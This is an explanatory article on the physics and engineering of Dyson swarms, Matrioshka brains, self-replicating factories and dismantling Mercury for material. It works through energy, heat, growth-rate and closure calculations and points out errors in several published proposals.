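Robert Bradbury proposed a computer made of several Dyson spheres, one inside another, and called it a "Matrioshka brain" after the Russian nesting dolls. The innermost sphere would run on starlight, and each of the others would run on waste heat from the sphere inside it. The design seems efficient because heat at 1,000 kelvin can still power an engine that releases its own waste heat at 400 kelvin.

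Wright finds that the inner shells add nothing to a computer at the Landauer limit. Leaving out constants, a shell at temperature T₁ around a star at T* can erase bits at a rate of 1/T₁ − 1/T*. A second shell at a lower temperature T₂, running on the first one's heat, adds 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. The T₁ terms cancel, and the total is 1/T₂ − 1/T*, which the outer shell could achieve alone. Inner shells reduce the total if the engines fall short of the Carnot limit. Nesting makes no difference to the amount of work that leaves the sphere, even with imperfect engines.

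Nesting shells does help with dissipative activity, because a second shell can use the same energy again at a lower temperature. Wright's example has five shells, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 kelvin, which together do work equal to 3.6 times the star's output. Energy is still conserved, because each use turns the same joules into cooler heat. An infinite number of shells between 1,000 and 10 kelvin would raise the multiple only to 5.4, and the coldest would be more than 1,500 AU from the star. Computers well above the Landauer limit can benefit in the same way if the energy they need per operation doesn't depend on temperature. Wright concedes that this could justify a Matrioshka brain. Today's chips use far more energy than the minimum and are closer to this case than to the ideal one, so his result counts against nesting mainly for nearly perfect computers.

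His argument for small, hot spheres is more general. A sphere at 0.1 AU does about a quarter of the computing of one at 1 AU with a hundredth of the area, so each square metre does 27 times as much. A builder with only enough material for a few collectors should put them as close to the star as they can survive. The best distance under the formula for work is about 1.6 times the star's radius, but solid parts would melt there, so heat resistance sets the practical limit. A builder with more material would fill in the sphere and then enlarge it. If the collectors followed random orbits, some would shade others, and the best arrangement for computing would let a little over a tenth of the light escape.

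These results assume that material is scarce and that the amount needed grows with the sphere's area. If energy were scarce instead, a builder would want a large, cold sphere, which does more computing per joule. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggested in 2016 that advanced civilizations might be waiting for the universe to cool before doing most of their computing, though Bennett, Hanson and Riedel disputed the idea in 2019. Wright also treats the star and the radiators as ideal black bodies, ignores light from elsewhere in the galaxy, and relies on circulators to stop heat flowing back inwards. He expects most corrections to be small, but warns that real builders would face constraints that nobody can guess.

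### Delay, cooling and communication

Such a computer would face limits besides energy. In June 2025 about 25 researchers met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss "Dyson minds", hypothetical artificial intelligences that run on the energy of stars or black holes. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports on the discussions. They mostly concerned giant black holes at the centres of galaxies, but several of the same limits apply around a star.

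The report puts the light-speed delay across a Dyson mind around a Sun-like star at about 10 minutes. A processor running at three billion cycles a second would complete almost two trillion cycles in that time. Light would cross a sphere with a radius of 0.1 AU in 100 seconds, but would take more than eight hours to cross one the size of Neptune's orbit. Larger spheres are colder and can therefore compute more efficiently, but they take longer to coordinate.

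Delay would limit what the operations could achieve together, though not their total number. Separate programs could run at full speed, but a calculation in which every step needed results from the far side would spend nearly all its time waiting. Curtis and colleagues suggest that delay may matter more than power in determining whether the machine could act as one mind or only as a loose federation. They expect fast local processes to do most of the computing, with slower ones combining the results.

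Builders could put the most tightly linked calculations in a compact centre and beam energy to it, but the centre would then need large radiators. At 394 kelvin, each square metre of radiator sheds 1,361 watts, roughly the power two H100s use, so a centre that drew a terawatt would need more than 700 square kilometres of radiator. The radiators would also need repairs, because particles from the star wear down their surfaces and make them shed heat less well.

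Moving large amounts of data is also difficult. The capacity of a radio or laser link depends on its bandwidth and on how strong the signal is relative to the noise. The workshop report gives the example of a link carrying a few gigabits per second, and suggests that spacecraft could deliver very large files on storage drives instead. By its formula, at 1 AU a courier that took a year would match a three-gigabit-per-second link if it carried about 12 petabytes, or roughly a thousand 12-terabyte drives. Faster links or many parallel ones would raise this break-even point but also use more power.

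## Self-replicating machines and exponential growth

A complete Dyson sphere at 1 AU has an area of about 2.8 × 10^17 square kilometres. A fixed set of factories that together made a million square kilometres of collectors a year would need 280 billion years to cover it, about 20 times the age of the universe. Molecular nanotechnology has the same problem. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, describes a molecular arm that Drexler designed on paper to place a million atoms a second. One such arm would take 1.6 trillion years to assemble a kilogram of carbon.

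Both proposals therefore rely on self-replicating machines, which are machines or factories that can make complete copies of themselves from supplied materials and energy. Drexler's arm contains only about 4 million atoms, so at its design speed it could place enough atoms for a second arm in four seconds. About 63 doublings would turn one arm into a kilogram of arms, which together could place a kilogram of atoms every four seconds. These figures ignore the supply of molecules and power. Freitas and Merkle also expect replication to make products cheap, as it does for wood and wheat, which grow from cells that copy themselves.

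In 1979 a NASA working group estimated how long it would take to make a million tons of solar cells, starting with 100 tons of machinery on the Moon. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the estimates as 6,000 years if the machinery only made solar cells and less than 20 years if it could also copy itself.

### Von Neumann's constructor

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) reviews two old arguments that machines can't reproduce and finds no insoluble paradox in either. The first is that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, just as an assembly line can make cars but cars can't make an assembly line. The second is that a machine would need a complete description of itself to make a copy. Since the description is part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. The answer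 to both comes from a scheme that the mathematician John von Neumann devised in the late 1940s.

His machine has four parts. Here φ(X) stands for a description of how to build a machine X.

- The constructor, A, builds any machine X from φ(X).
- The copier, B, duplicates any description without following it.
- The controller, C, switches the other two on in turn.
- The stored description, φ(A + B + C), covers the first three parts but not itself.

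The controller first starts the copier, which duplicates the description. It then starts the constructor, which follows the description to build a new A + B + C. Finally it attaches the duplicate description to the new machine, which can now do the same.

The machine uses its description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as data to copy. Because the new machine gets its description by copying, the description doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would lead to an infinite regress. Both uses are necessary. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) points out that if a constructor follows its own description but doesn't copy it, its offspring cannot reproduce until someone supplies a description. A machine that only copied its description would not build a new machine.

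The scheme also answers the argument about complexity. If the description covers an extra device, D, the machine A + B + C builds A + B + C + D, which is more complex than its parent, and passes on the longer description. D could be anything the constructor can build, including equipment for making solar collectors.

Biologists later found much the same arrangement in living cells. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* matches the constructor to ribosomes, the copier to the enzymes that duplicate DNA, the controller to the molecules that switch genes on and off, and the description to DNA. The match is approximate because cells are more complicated.

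Von Neumann proved that his scheme works on an imaginary grid of squares, each of which can be in one of 29 states. He described a mechanical version only informally, as a machine floating among spare parts that it picks up and joins. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of a history by Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin, notes that von Neumann left out fuel, energy and self-repair. He also took the parts for granted, and how much that matters depends on how complete they are. NASA's team gave the example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot.

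### Closure

The closure of a replicating system is the share of its parts, materials and information that it can provide itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981) distinguish closure of matter, energy and information. For parts, they ask whether the system can make every kind, enough of each kind, and all of them fast enough.

Every machine that a designer adds to fill a gap has parts of its own, which may need further machines. Suppose that making each part requires r new parts on average. A factory that starts with n parts then needs

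n(1 + r + r² + r³ + …)

parts altogether. If r is less than 1, the sum is n/(1 − r), and the factory is finite. At r = 0.9, for example, it needs ten times as many parts as the first draft. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. One lathe can make parts for many machines, which helps to keep r low.

Human industry shows that full closure is possible at the scale of an industrial economy run by people, because the world's factories together can make all the machines inside them. Freitas and Zachary concede that nobody knows how small a self-sustaining machine economy could be.

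### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, four members of a NASA study at the University of Santa Clara outlined a self-replicating factory for the Moon. It would start as a 100-ton "seed", laid out as a disc 120 metres across under a roof of solar cells. Robots would dig up lunar soil and carry it to a chemical plant, which would extract the useful elements. Other machines would cast and cut the parts, and robots would assemble them. The seed would use about 1.7 megawatts and produce 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one copy.

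Freitas, who was on the team, and Zachary explain that the 100 tons and the one year were both trial values. The mass was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. The team then estimated the machinery needed and found it consistent with those values, but Freitas and Zachary call the numbers crude and the design a proof of principle. The study therefore gives little reason to treat one year as a forecast.

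The study cites closure of 90 to 96 percent, but that range comes from earlier studies of space factories that did not replicate. Its own calculation covers only chemical elements. With a design limited to 18 elements, the factory would have to process 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of its own mass, or 4,500 tons for a full copy. If it used all 84 elements in an estimate based on US industry, it would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram. In either case, 14 kilograms or less would supply over 90 percent of what it needed, so most of the digging would be for the last few rare elements. Even with the right elements, the factory might not be able to make every part.

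Computer chips are the hardest part for a self-replicating factory to make. Engineers call items that must come from outside "vitamin parts", and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes the engineer George Friedman as saying that microelectronics tops everyone's list of them. Making a few ounces of chips takes many tons of equipment, and a factory with full closure would have to make that equipment too. The problem has grown since 1980. A single machine for printing the most advanced chips now weighs more than NASA's entire seed. But chips are so light that it makes sense to import them at first.

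Importing parts from Earth is practical only while the system is small. At 96 percent closure, each 100-ton copy needs four tons from Earth, 25 times less than shipping the whole factory. But the imports needed double each time the number of factories doubles. Starting from one factory, ten doublings would take about 4,000 tons of imports, and 20 doublings about 4 million. So partial closure can start an industry in space, but can't grow it to the size of a Dyson swarm.

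Later proposals work toward full self-replication gradually. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017), by Philip Metzger and colleagues, starts with machines that cannot fully replicate and that people operate from Earth. In their simple model, landing as little as 12 tons on the Moon over about 20 years could be enough to reach full closure. Alex Ellery prefers simpler machines. His 2016 paper *Are self replicating machines feasible* calls for nearly 100 percent closure, including the tools that make the parts. His *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes machines made mainly from common lunar minerals, with some asteroid material for what the Moon lacks.

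Freitas and Merkle expect closure to be easier for molecular machines. Drexler's arm has about 50 parts, so it weighs only about 50 times as much as the average part it would have to make, whereas chip-making equipment weighs around 35,000 times as much as its product. This comparison leaves out the computers, power supply and feedstock machinery that a nanofactory would also need to copy. The nanofactory's designers would first have to show that the arm works.

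### How growth adds up, and what ends it

If every factory makes one copy of itself in each doubling time τ, the number of factories after a time t is

N = N0 · 2^(t/τ),

where N0 is the number at the start. Since 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion, 40 doublings separate one factory from a trillion. Starting with a thousand factories would save only ten of them, so the doubling time matters much more than the size of the first investment. The models for taking Mercury apart use the same kind of growth.

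| Replicator | Doubling time | Time for 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* bacterium in rich food | 20 minutes | 13 hours |
| NASA's lunar factory | 1 year (assumed) | 40 years |
| Industry growing 1 percent a year, as in Dyson's example | 70 years | 2,800 years |
| Freitas's 1980 design for a replicating space probe | 500 years | 20,000 years |

Freitas and Zachary suggest that the lunar factory could grow even faster, reaching an annual output of 4 billion tons after 18 years. This assumes that all the existing machines can work together on each new unit without getting in each other's way. With simple doubling, after a year to set up the seed, reaching that output would take 26 years.

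No real population follows the formula for long. If a single *E. coli* and its descendants kept doubling every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in under two days, but real colonies run out of food long before that. Copies of the lunar factory's seed, each 120 metres across, would cover the Moon's whole surface after about 32 doublings, before their number reached a trillion.

They would run short of energy at about the same point, since a trillion seeds would need 130 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Moon. Factories orbiting the Sun could multiply much further. If each used 1.7 megawatts, they would need the Sun's entire output after about 68 doublings.

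Heat limits how fast self-replicating machines can double. Copying itself in a year, the seed would release about 150 watts per square metre, which is easy to radiate away. If it copied itself in a day, with the same energy per copy and the same area, it would release about 55,000 watts per square metre. To radiate that much, its surface would have to reach roughly 990 kelvin, which is above aluminium's melting point of 933 kelvin.

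Transport also limits exponential growth. Freitas and Zachary cite an argument that machines packed together on a plane soon enclose one another, leaving only those at the edge with room to build. The total then rises only as the square of time. They reply that roads and conveyors could keep the inner machines supplied and useful. That would delay the slowdown but not prevent it, because goods and machines can travel only so fast. In open space, a population spreading outwards at a fixed top speed can eventually grow no faster than the cube of time.

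Errors can end growth even when resources are plentiful. If a machine has a probability p of producing a working copy in each cycle, and a probability q of breaking down for good, the population multiplies by 1 + p − q per cycle, so it shrinks if q is larger than p. The machine's description can also pick up errors when it is copied. NASA's team estimated that describing the seed would take 272 billion bits, so with one error per trillion bits, about a quarter of the copies would contain at least one mistake. Stored duplicates and automatic checks can easily correct such errors. Worn tools that make slightly worse tools are a harder problem, because the factory has to measure and repair physical parts with instruments it also made.

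### What living cells prove

Every bacterium is a self-replicating machine, so physics permits such machines. Armstrong and Sandberg draw on living examples in their design for a probe that copies itself on arrival in another galaxy. They note that *E. coli* has a mass of about 5 × 10^−16 kilograms, and that a one-gram acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns. From examples like these, they settle on a replicator of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They keep the 500-ton mass of Freitas's probe as an upper limit.

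Bacteria support part of this argument. They show that a replicator can be microscopic, gather its own materials and energy, run without supervision, and keep copying errors low enough for its lineage to persist for billions of years. *E. coli* can make all its parts from sugar and a few simple salts, so a replicator doesn't need a supply of complex components.

A bacterium works in liquid water, which brings it food, carries away its waste and lets its molecules drift into contact with one another. In a vacuum the water would evaporate or freeze, and the bacterium's chemistry would stop. Its proteins are soft, and although some organisms make hard materials such as shell and bone, none is known to build itself out of aluminium, steel or diamond. Cells therefore don't prove that a small machine could copy itself from such materials or on an airless asteroid.

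An acorn has to grow into an oak before it can produce another acorn, which takes decades and produces tons of wood. One gram is therefore the mass of the seed, not of the whole system that replicates. Most of the tree's mass also comes from carbon dioxide and water, which wind and rain deliver. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that an asteroid would be less hospitable, but they answer that roots already extract materials from many environments and that a designed replicator could also carry lasers and chemical instruments. That is a reasonable hope, but the replicator would have to copy that equipment too.

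Unlike cells, factories work metal and make chips, and some of their products operate in a vacuum. But neither cells nor factories combine a cell's compactness and independence with the ability to build with industrial materials. No known physical law forbids a system that does both, but its minimum size and doubling time remain unknown.

### The nearest artificial systems

Freitas and Merkle's book is still the broadest guide to the field. According to the Foresight Institute's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines book now free online*, it covers every self-replicating system, proposed or built, that was publicly known by 2004, and sorts the possible designs along 137 dimensions. Having so many dimensions is useful because calling a machine "self-replicating" means little unless we know what parts it starts with.

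In the 2000s, Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University built a robot from a stack of fist-sized cubes that could assemble another stack like itself. But each cube already contained a microprocessor, a motor and electromagnets, as Weiss reported in Science News. Lano (2024), in *Mechanical Self-replication*, describes a system that starts from simpler parts. Its six kinds of small machine are made from five kinds of block, and together they sort blocks and build with them according to a stored code.

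Lipson, now at Columbia University, has since worked on robots that grow. Columbia Engineering's *Robot Metabolism* describes bar-shaped modules called Truss Links, which joined into flat shapes and then folded into three-dimensional robots. One tetrahedral robot added another link and used it like a walking stick, which made it more than 66.5 percent faster downhill. The work appeared in *Science Advances* in the summer of 2025, according to a summary of a Financial Times article by Delfineo (2026). Lipson eventually wants a set of about 20 building blocks from which any robot could assemble itself, much as living things build proteins from 20 amino acids.

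NASA's team planned to develop its factory in three stages. Robots would first assemble copies of themselves from ready-made modules, then from smaller components such as chips, motors and gears, and finally build the machines that make those components. *Self-replicating systems*, a NASA report by Vontiesenhausen and Darbro from the same year, laid out a 20-year programme of development and demonstration. NASA did not fund the team's plan. The Cornell and Columbia robots both use ready-made modules, which places them at its first stage, and neither can make a motor or a chip.

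## Taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm

The best-known plan for building a Dyson swarm by exponential growth uses Mercury as raw material. Mercury has weak gravity, almost no atmosphere and very strong sunlight. About 9,000 watts fall on each square metre that faces the Sun, more than six times as much as at Earth's distance. Taking the whole planet apart against its own gravity would require 1.8 × 10^30 joules, about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 80 minutes.

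Robert Bradbury, who also proposed the Matrioshka brain, argued for the plan on an internet mailing list. Leitl (1999), in *SPACE*, quotes his estimate that dismantling Mercury and capturing the Sun's entire output would take about 11 days, using panels of one kilogram per square metre. In reply, Bradbury (1999), in *SPACE*, explained that a growing array of solar collectors would beam power back to Mercury, where mass drivers (long tracks that accelerate cargo with magnetic fields) across the surface would launch selected material into space. When another member asked him to spare the planet, Bradbury (2000), in a later *SPACE* thread, answered that its location was too useful.

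### Armstrong and Sandberg's model

Armstrong and Sandberg say Bradbury's unpublished analysis inspired their own, slower version. They wanted a power source for launching probes to other galaxies, and they chose a swarm at roughly Mercury's distance from the Sun. A complete sphere at that distance has an area of 4.21 × 10^22 square metres. Half of Mercury's mass, spread evenly over that area, would provide 3.92 kilograms per square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg call this ample, and expect real collectors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of struts.

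They make five assumptions:

- A third of the sunlight that reaches the collectors arrives on Mercury as usable power, after losses in concentrating, converting and beaming it.
- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
- A tenth of the power goes into launching material, which takes about nine megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and reprocessing, or becomes waste.
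- Turning launched material into working collectors in the right orbits takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

These assumptions create a feedback loop in which power launches material, the material becomes collectors, and the collectors supply more power. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. They assume that material takes five years to process, so the swarm would be complete after about 36 years.

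### Why the model grows so fast

One square kilometre of panels near Mercury receives 9 gigawatts of sunlight and delivers 3 gigawatts. A tenth of that, 300 megawatts, can launch 33 kilograms a second. Over five years this adds up to 5.3 million tonnes, of which half is usable. At 3.92 kilograms per square metre, that is enough for about 670 square kilometres of new collectors. In general,

growth factor = (sunlight × efficiency × launch share × time × usable share) / (launch energy × collector mass),

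where the launch energy is per kilogram and the sunlight and collector mass are per square metre.

If every five-year cycle multiplied the area by 670, six cycles would turn one square kilometre into 9 × 10^16 square kilometres, about twice the area of the complete sphere. The five years are therefore a processing delay, not a doubling time. Growing from one square kilometre to a complete sphere takes about 55 doublings, which would take 275 years at five years each.

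Counting in whole cycles makes the growth look slightly too fast, because material launched in the fifth year isn't ready until the tenth. With continuous launching and a five-year delay, the area eventually grows about 140-fold every five years, or doubles every eight or nine months. The last of Mercury's material is then launched after about 35 years, which is close enough to Armstrong and Sandberg's 31 years to show that the loop works as they describe.

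In this model, a collector produces enough energy in less than three days to process and launch its replacement. Nearly all of the 31 years is waiting time, so even large errors in the energy figures wouldn't change the result much. If launching took ten times as much energy, the project would need about nine cycles instead of six. Starting with a single square metre of panels would add about two cycles. Doubling the waiting time would matter more, stretching the project to more than 50 years.

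At one-third efficiency, a complete swarm would deliver 1.3 × 10^26 watts, enough to recover in about four hours the 1.8 × 10^30 joules spent on dismantling Mercury. Recovering the other nine-tenths of the energy budget as well would take less than two days in total. Boyle's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* reports a popular objection, based on a calculation by Alex Knapp of Forbes, that recovering the energy spent on dismantling Mercury would take 174 years. That can't be right for a complete swarm, because it implies an output of only about a millionth of the Sun's.

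### Machinery has to grow as fast as power

The growth factor contains no term for mines, refineries, launchers or the factories that make them. Extra power is useful only if machinery is ready to use it, so the model relies on the unstated assumption that this machinery multiplies as fast as the collectors do. The machinery would have to double every eight or nine months for more than 30 years. At the one-year doubling time that NASA's team assumed for its lunar factory, 55 doublings would take 55 years.

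Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, instead calculates the growth of a whole factory, whose power station, materials plant, workshops and transport system all grow together. After about 50 doublings, it would have 10^19 tons of structure and machinery and produce 3 × 10^24 watts, a little under 1 percent of the Sun's output. That would take 50 years if each doubling took one year, or 500 years if each took ten. This method is safer because it doesn't let the collectors grow faster than the equipment that builds them.

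The last stage of the Mercury plan would remove most of the planet in four years. This means launching about 2 × 10^15 kilograms every second, or 27 kilograms from each square metre of the original surface. Each second's launch would be 20 times the roughly 100 billion tonnes of raw material that humanity now extracts in a year. The ground under the mines and launchers would sink by more than 400 metres a day. Sandberg has since said that he worries less about energy and waste heat than about working out how many machines of each kind to build at each moment.

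### A smaller swarm with too few launchers

A design for a swarm around Mars shows what happens when launchers don't keep up. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* (Smith, 2022) proposes more than 5.5 billion satellites. Within fifty years of the start of construction, they would supply as much power as humanity used in 2019. In the 2021 version of the paper, *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, each satellite has a mirror 20 metres across and a total mass of about 290 kilograms. It reflects sunlight to stations on Mars, which turn it into electricity and beam the power to Earth.

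Smith prefers Mars because it is cooler and easier to reach. A spacecraft must change its speed by 12.6 kilometres a second to enter orbit around Mercury, compared with 2.8 for Mars. Mercury's surface temperature ranges from 449 °C by day to −170 °C at night, and a full day-night cycle lasts 176 Earth days.

In Smith's simulation, a mass driver launches one satellite every five seconds. With a single driver, the swarm grows by about 6 million satellites a year and is still far short of its target after 125 years, however much power it collects. If the builders add one driver a year and keep 90 percent of the power on Mars, they reach the target in 47 years. The number of drivers grows linearly, so the number of satellites grows only as the square of time, not exponentially as Smith says. If the drivers doubled every year instead, they could launch 5.5 billion satellites in a little over nine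 years, provided that factories and power kept pace.

Smith also assumes that each satellite takes 10^12 joules to produce, which is nearly 20 times as much per kilogram as Armstrong and Sandberg allow for a finished collector. With his figure, the Mercury model takes about eleven cycles instead of six, so the swarm would take decades longer to build but would still grow exponentially.

Smith's Mars design needs correcting. Mars is 1.52 AU from the Sun, not the 1.88 AU he gives, which is the length of its year in Earth years. The sunlight there is therefore about 50 percent stronger than he assumes. At the thickness he states, five centimetres, each mirror would have a mass of about 90 tonnes, not the 90 kilograms he uses. A 90-kilogram mirror would have to be about 0.05 millimetres thick. He also places the mirrors only 55 kilometres above Mars. Spacecraft have used the Martian air at around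 100 kilometres to slow down, so large, light mirrors at 55 kilometres would quickly fall. A thinner mirror in a higher orbit would avoid both problems, though its beam would spread over a wider area of ground.

The published abstract describes the swarm's efficiency as 0.74 to 2.77 percent of the Sun's output, but in the full text these percentages measure how much of the light hitting the mirrors reaches Earth as usable power. The mirrors would intercept only about two trillionths of the Sun's light.

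### How much heat Mercury can shed

In 1999, Leitl objected to Bradbury's plan on the grounds that Mercury's surface is already hot, and he doubted that delicate machinery could survive even ten times more incoming power. A blog post, *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, quantifies this objection.

Like a Dyson sphere, Mercury can get rid of its machines' waste heat only by radiating it. At 1,000 kelvin, its surface of about 7.5 × 10^13 square metres can radiate about 4 × 10^18 watts. If lifting material produces one joule of waste heat for every joule that goes into the lifting, the lifting power is limited to the same 4 × 10^18 watts. Removing the whole planet takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which at that power would take about 14,000 years.

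| Surface temperature | What the temperature means | Heat radiated (watts) | Time to remove Mercury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Just above aluminium's melting point | 4.2 × 10^18 | 13,500 years |
| 2,000 K | Much of Mercury's rock and metal melts | 6.8 × 10^19 | 840 years |
| 3,000 K | Much of it boils | 3.4 × 10^20 | 170 years |
| 4,000 K | Near the highest melting point of any known material | 1.1 × 10^21 | About 50 years |

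Even these times are optimistic. Armstrong and Sandberg put only a tenth of the power into launching, and if the other nine-tenths all became heat on Mercury, each time in the table would be nine times longer. The planet's surface would also shrink as the work went on, leaving less area to radiate heat. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the problem of cooling the core and suggest its heat might help power the project, but their calculation sets no limit on temperature. The 31-year estimate therefore doesn't hold for a project that launches the whole planet from its surface with ordinary machines.

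The heat limit would take effect about two decades into the project by the blog post's estimate, when the project would already be enormous. At 1,000 kelvin, Mercury could still launch about 1.5 × 10^19 kilograms a year. Even with the heavy collectors and half the material wasted, each year's launches would add nearly 6 × 10^21 watts of usable power, almost 300 million times what humanity uses today. Because of the heat limit, a complete swarm of heavy collectors would take thousands of years, but a partial one could supply an immense amount of energy within decades.

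### Ways around the heat limit

Mercury itself can't absorb much of the heat. By the blog post's calculation, the Sun's full power, spread evenly through the planet, would warm it by more than one degree per second. Heat also travels only about 25 metres through rock in a decade. Launching the material while it is still hot would help a little, but rock at 1,000 kelvin carries away only about half a megajoule per kilogram, while lifting each kilogram produces nine megajoules of waste heat.

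Another idea is to boil the planet. If all the Sun's power reached Mercury, the surface would need to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. Iron atoms at that temperature average 6,000 metres a second, faster than Mercury's escape speed of about 4,300. The mirrors suggested in the blog post can't heat anything beyond the temperature of the Sun's surface, 5,772 kelvin, because heat would then flow from a colder body to a hotter one without any work. At 5,772 kelvin, iron atoms average only 1,500 metres a second. Collectors that turned sunlight into electricity to power lasers or microwave beams could exceed this temperature, since electrical work carries no entropy, but the builders would then have to catch the vapour.

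More efficient launchers would produce less heat. To remove Mercury in four years at 1,000 kelvin, the whole surface operation, including the power receivers, mines, refineries and launchers, could waste no more than about 0.03 percent of the energy that goes into lifting. The blog post suggests throwing material only a few hundred metres up, where a passing satellite would catch it and absorb most of the heat from the collision, though it is an open question whether the satellite would survive.

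Larger radiators could also carry away more heat. If waste heat equalled lifting power, removing the planet in four years would require radiators at 1,000 kelvin with about 3,400 times Mercury's surface area, roughly the area of a sphere twice as wide as Jupiter. The blog post discusses supporting the radiators on orbital rings, bands of material that circle a planet fast enough to hold up stationary platforms. Nobody has built an orbital ring, and pumps would have to move hot fluid across the whole structure.

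Smaller bodies would take less time to take apart. For a given density, the energy needed grows with the fifth power of the body's radius, while the surface that radiates heat grows only with the square. The time needed at a fixed temperature therefore grows with the cube of the radius. Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt, has about a fifth of Mercury's radius and is less dense. By the same calculation, builders could take it apart at 1,000 kelvin in about 15 years. Sunlight there is about 50 times weaker than at Mercury, so the first collectors would take longer to recover the energy spent on them. The whole asteroid belt has less than 1 percent of Mercury's mass, so it could not supply a complete swarm of 3.92-kilogram collectors.

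Sandberg later came to prefer swarms of light foil, similar to the sheets that sunlight can hold up, because they use less material. He remarked that he would then need only the biggest asteroids and could leave Mercury alone. The next table shows how the mass of a complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun depends on the average mass per square metre. The lifting times again assume a surface at 1,000 kelvin and waste heat equal to lifting power, but here the builders launch only what they use.

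| Mass per square metre | Total mass (kg) | Share of Mercury | Lifting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.92 kg (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 1.7 × 10^23 | 50% | 9,200 years |
| 1 kg (Bradbury) | 4.2 × 10^22 | 13% | 2,700 years |
| 100 g | 4.2 × 10^21 | 1.3% | 290 years |
| 10 g | 4.2 × 10^20 | 0.13% | 29 years |
| 1 g | 4.2 × 10^19 | 0.013% | 3 years |

If the collectors were foil weighing one gram per square metre, lifting all of them would take about 3.8 × 10^26 joules, as much energy as the Sun gives off in one second. Making them would take a layer of Mercury less than 200 metres deep, or less than 5 percent of Ceres. Heat would then be no objection to lifting the collectors, though the swarm would also need other parts.

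### What a foil swarm would still need

Mercury is rich in iron, but most of it lies in the core. According to Smith, the crust is about 7 percent aluminium and 1 percent iron, so a swarm made from the crust would more likely use aluminium. The builders would have to dig up a layer nearly three kilometres deep and process about 14 kilograms of rock for each kilogram of foil. If they launched all that rock and refined it in space, lifting would take about 40 years instead of three. Refining on the surface would avoid this, but smelting aluminium on Earth uses about 50 megajoules of electricity per kilogram, more than five times the energy needed to launch it from Mercury. If all the smelting energy became heat on the surface, radiating it away at 1,000 kelvin would add about 16 years.

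Each collector also needs a computer and some means of control. The foil of a square-kilometre collector would weigh a tonne, so a one-kilogram controller would add little mass. But the swarm would need 4 × 10^16 controllers, with a total mass of about 40 trillion tonnes. Earth could not supply them, so the factories would have to make their own chips.

A collector launched from Mercury stays in roughly Mercury's orbit. To cover the Sun's poles, some collectors must move into orbits tilted by 90 degrees, which requires a change in speed of about 68 kilometres a second and about 250 times as much energy per kilogram as escaping from Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years for processing, including placing the collectors, but at 3.92 kilograms per square metre, sunlight alone would take more than a century to move collectors into these orbits, so they would need engines and a great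 deal of propellant. Sunlight could move foil of one gram per square metre into the same orbits within months, so reducing the collectors' mass helps with steering as well as with heat.

Radiators may be the heaviest part. Reflective foil only redirects light to a focus, where an engine turns it into useful power. An engine that is one-third efficient must shed about 6,000 watts of heat for each square metre of foil. A radiator at 1,000 kelvin sheds 57,000 watts per square metre, so it needs about a tenth of the foil's area. If radiators and their pipes weighed one kilogram per square metre, they would add roughly 100 grams for each square metre of foil, a hundred times the foil's mass. Lifting them from Mercury would take nearly 300 years with the planet's surface at 1,000 kelvin.

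Thin solar cells could radiate heat from their own surfaces, so they would not need separate radiators. But a complete sphere at Mercury's distance would reach 630 kelvin, too hot for ordinary silicon cells to work, and a larger, cooler sphere would need more material. If builders stayed at Mercury's distance and wanted to finish lifting the material within 30 years, the whole swarm, including engines and radiators, could average only about 10 grams per square metre.

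## What molecular nanotechnology is, and how it would work

Building a Dyson swarm would require factories that multiply quickly. The fastest-multiplying factories anyone has designed in detail are those of molecular nanotechnology. Their central process is mechanosynthesis, which means mechanically positioning reacting molecules so that a chemical bond forms at a chosen place.

### How it differs from other nanotechnology

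The word "nanotechnology" usually means something much broader than molecular nanotechnology. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative uses it for the understanding and control of matter at scales of about 1 to 100 nanometres. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, notes that carbon nanotubes and DNA origami (strands of DNA that fold themselves into a designed shape) both count as nanotechnology in this sense. Neither lets anyone program the manufacture of large objects with atomic precision.

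| Technique | What people control | Finest control | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanomaterials, such as nanotubes | Temperature, pressure and catalyst | Average size and structure | Powders, fibres and coatings |
| Chip fabrication | Patterns of light and etching on a wafer | Features many atoms wide | Chips with billions of parts |
| Ordinary chemical synthesis | Which molecules mix, and in what conditions | Single bonds | Identical small molecules, by the tonne |
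| DNA origami | The sequence of each strand | A few nanometres | Shapes about 100 nanometres across |
| Molecular nanotechnology (proposed) | Where each reactive molecule touches the product | About 0.1 nanometres | Objects of a kilogram or more |

Features on computer chips are larger than the chips' labels suggest. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) reports that the closest metal wires on a "3-nanometre" chip are spaced about 24 nanometres apart, centre to centre, which is roughly the width of 100 silicon atoms.

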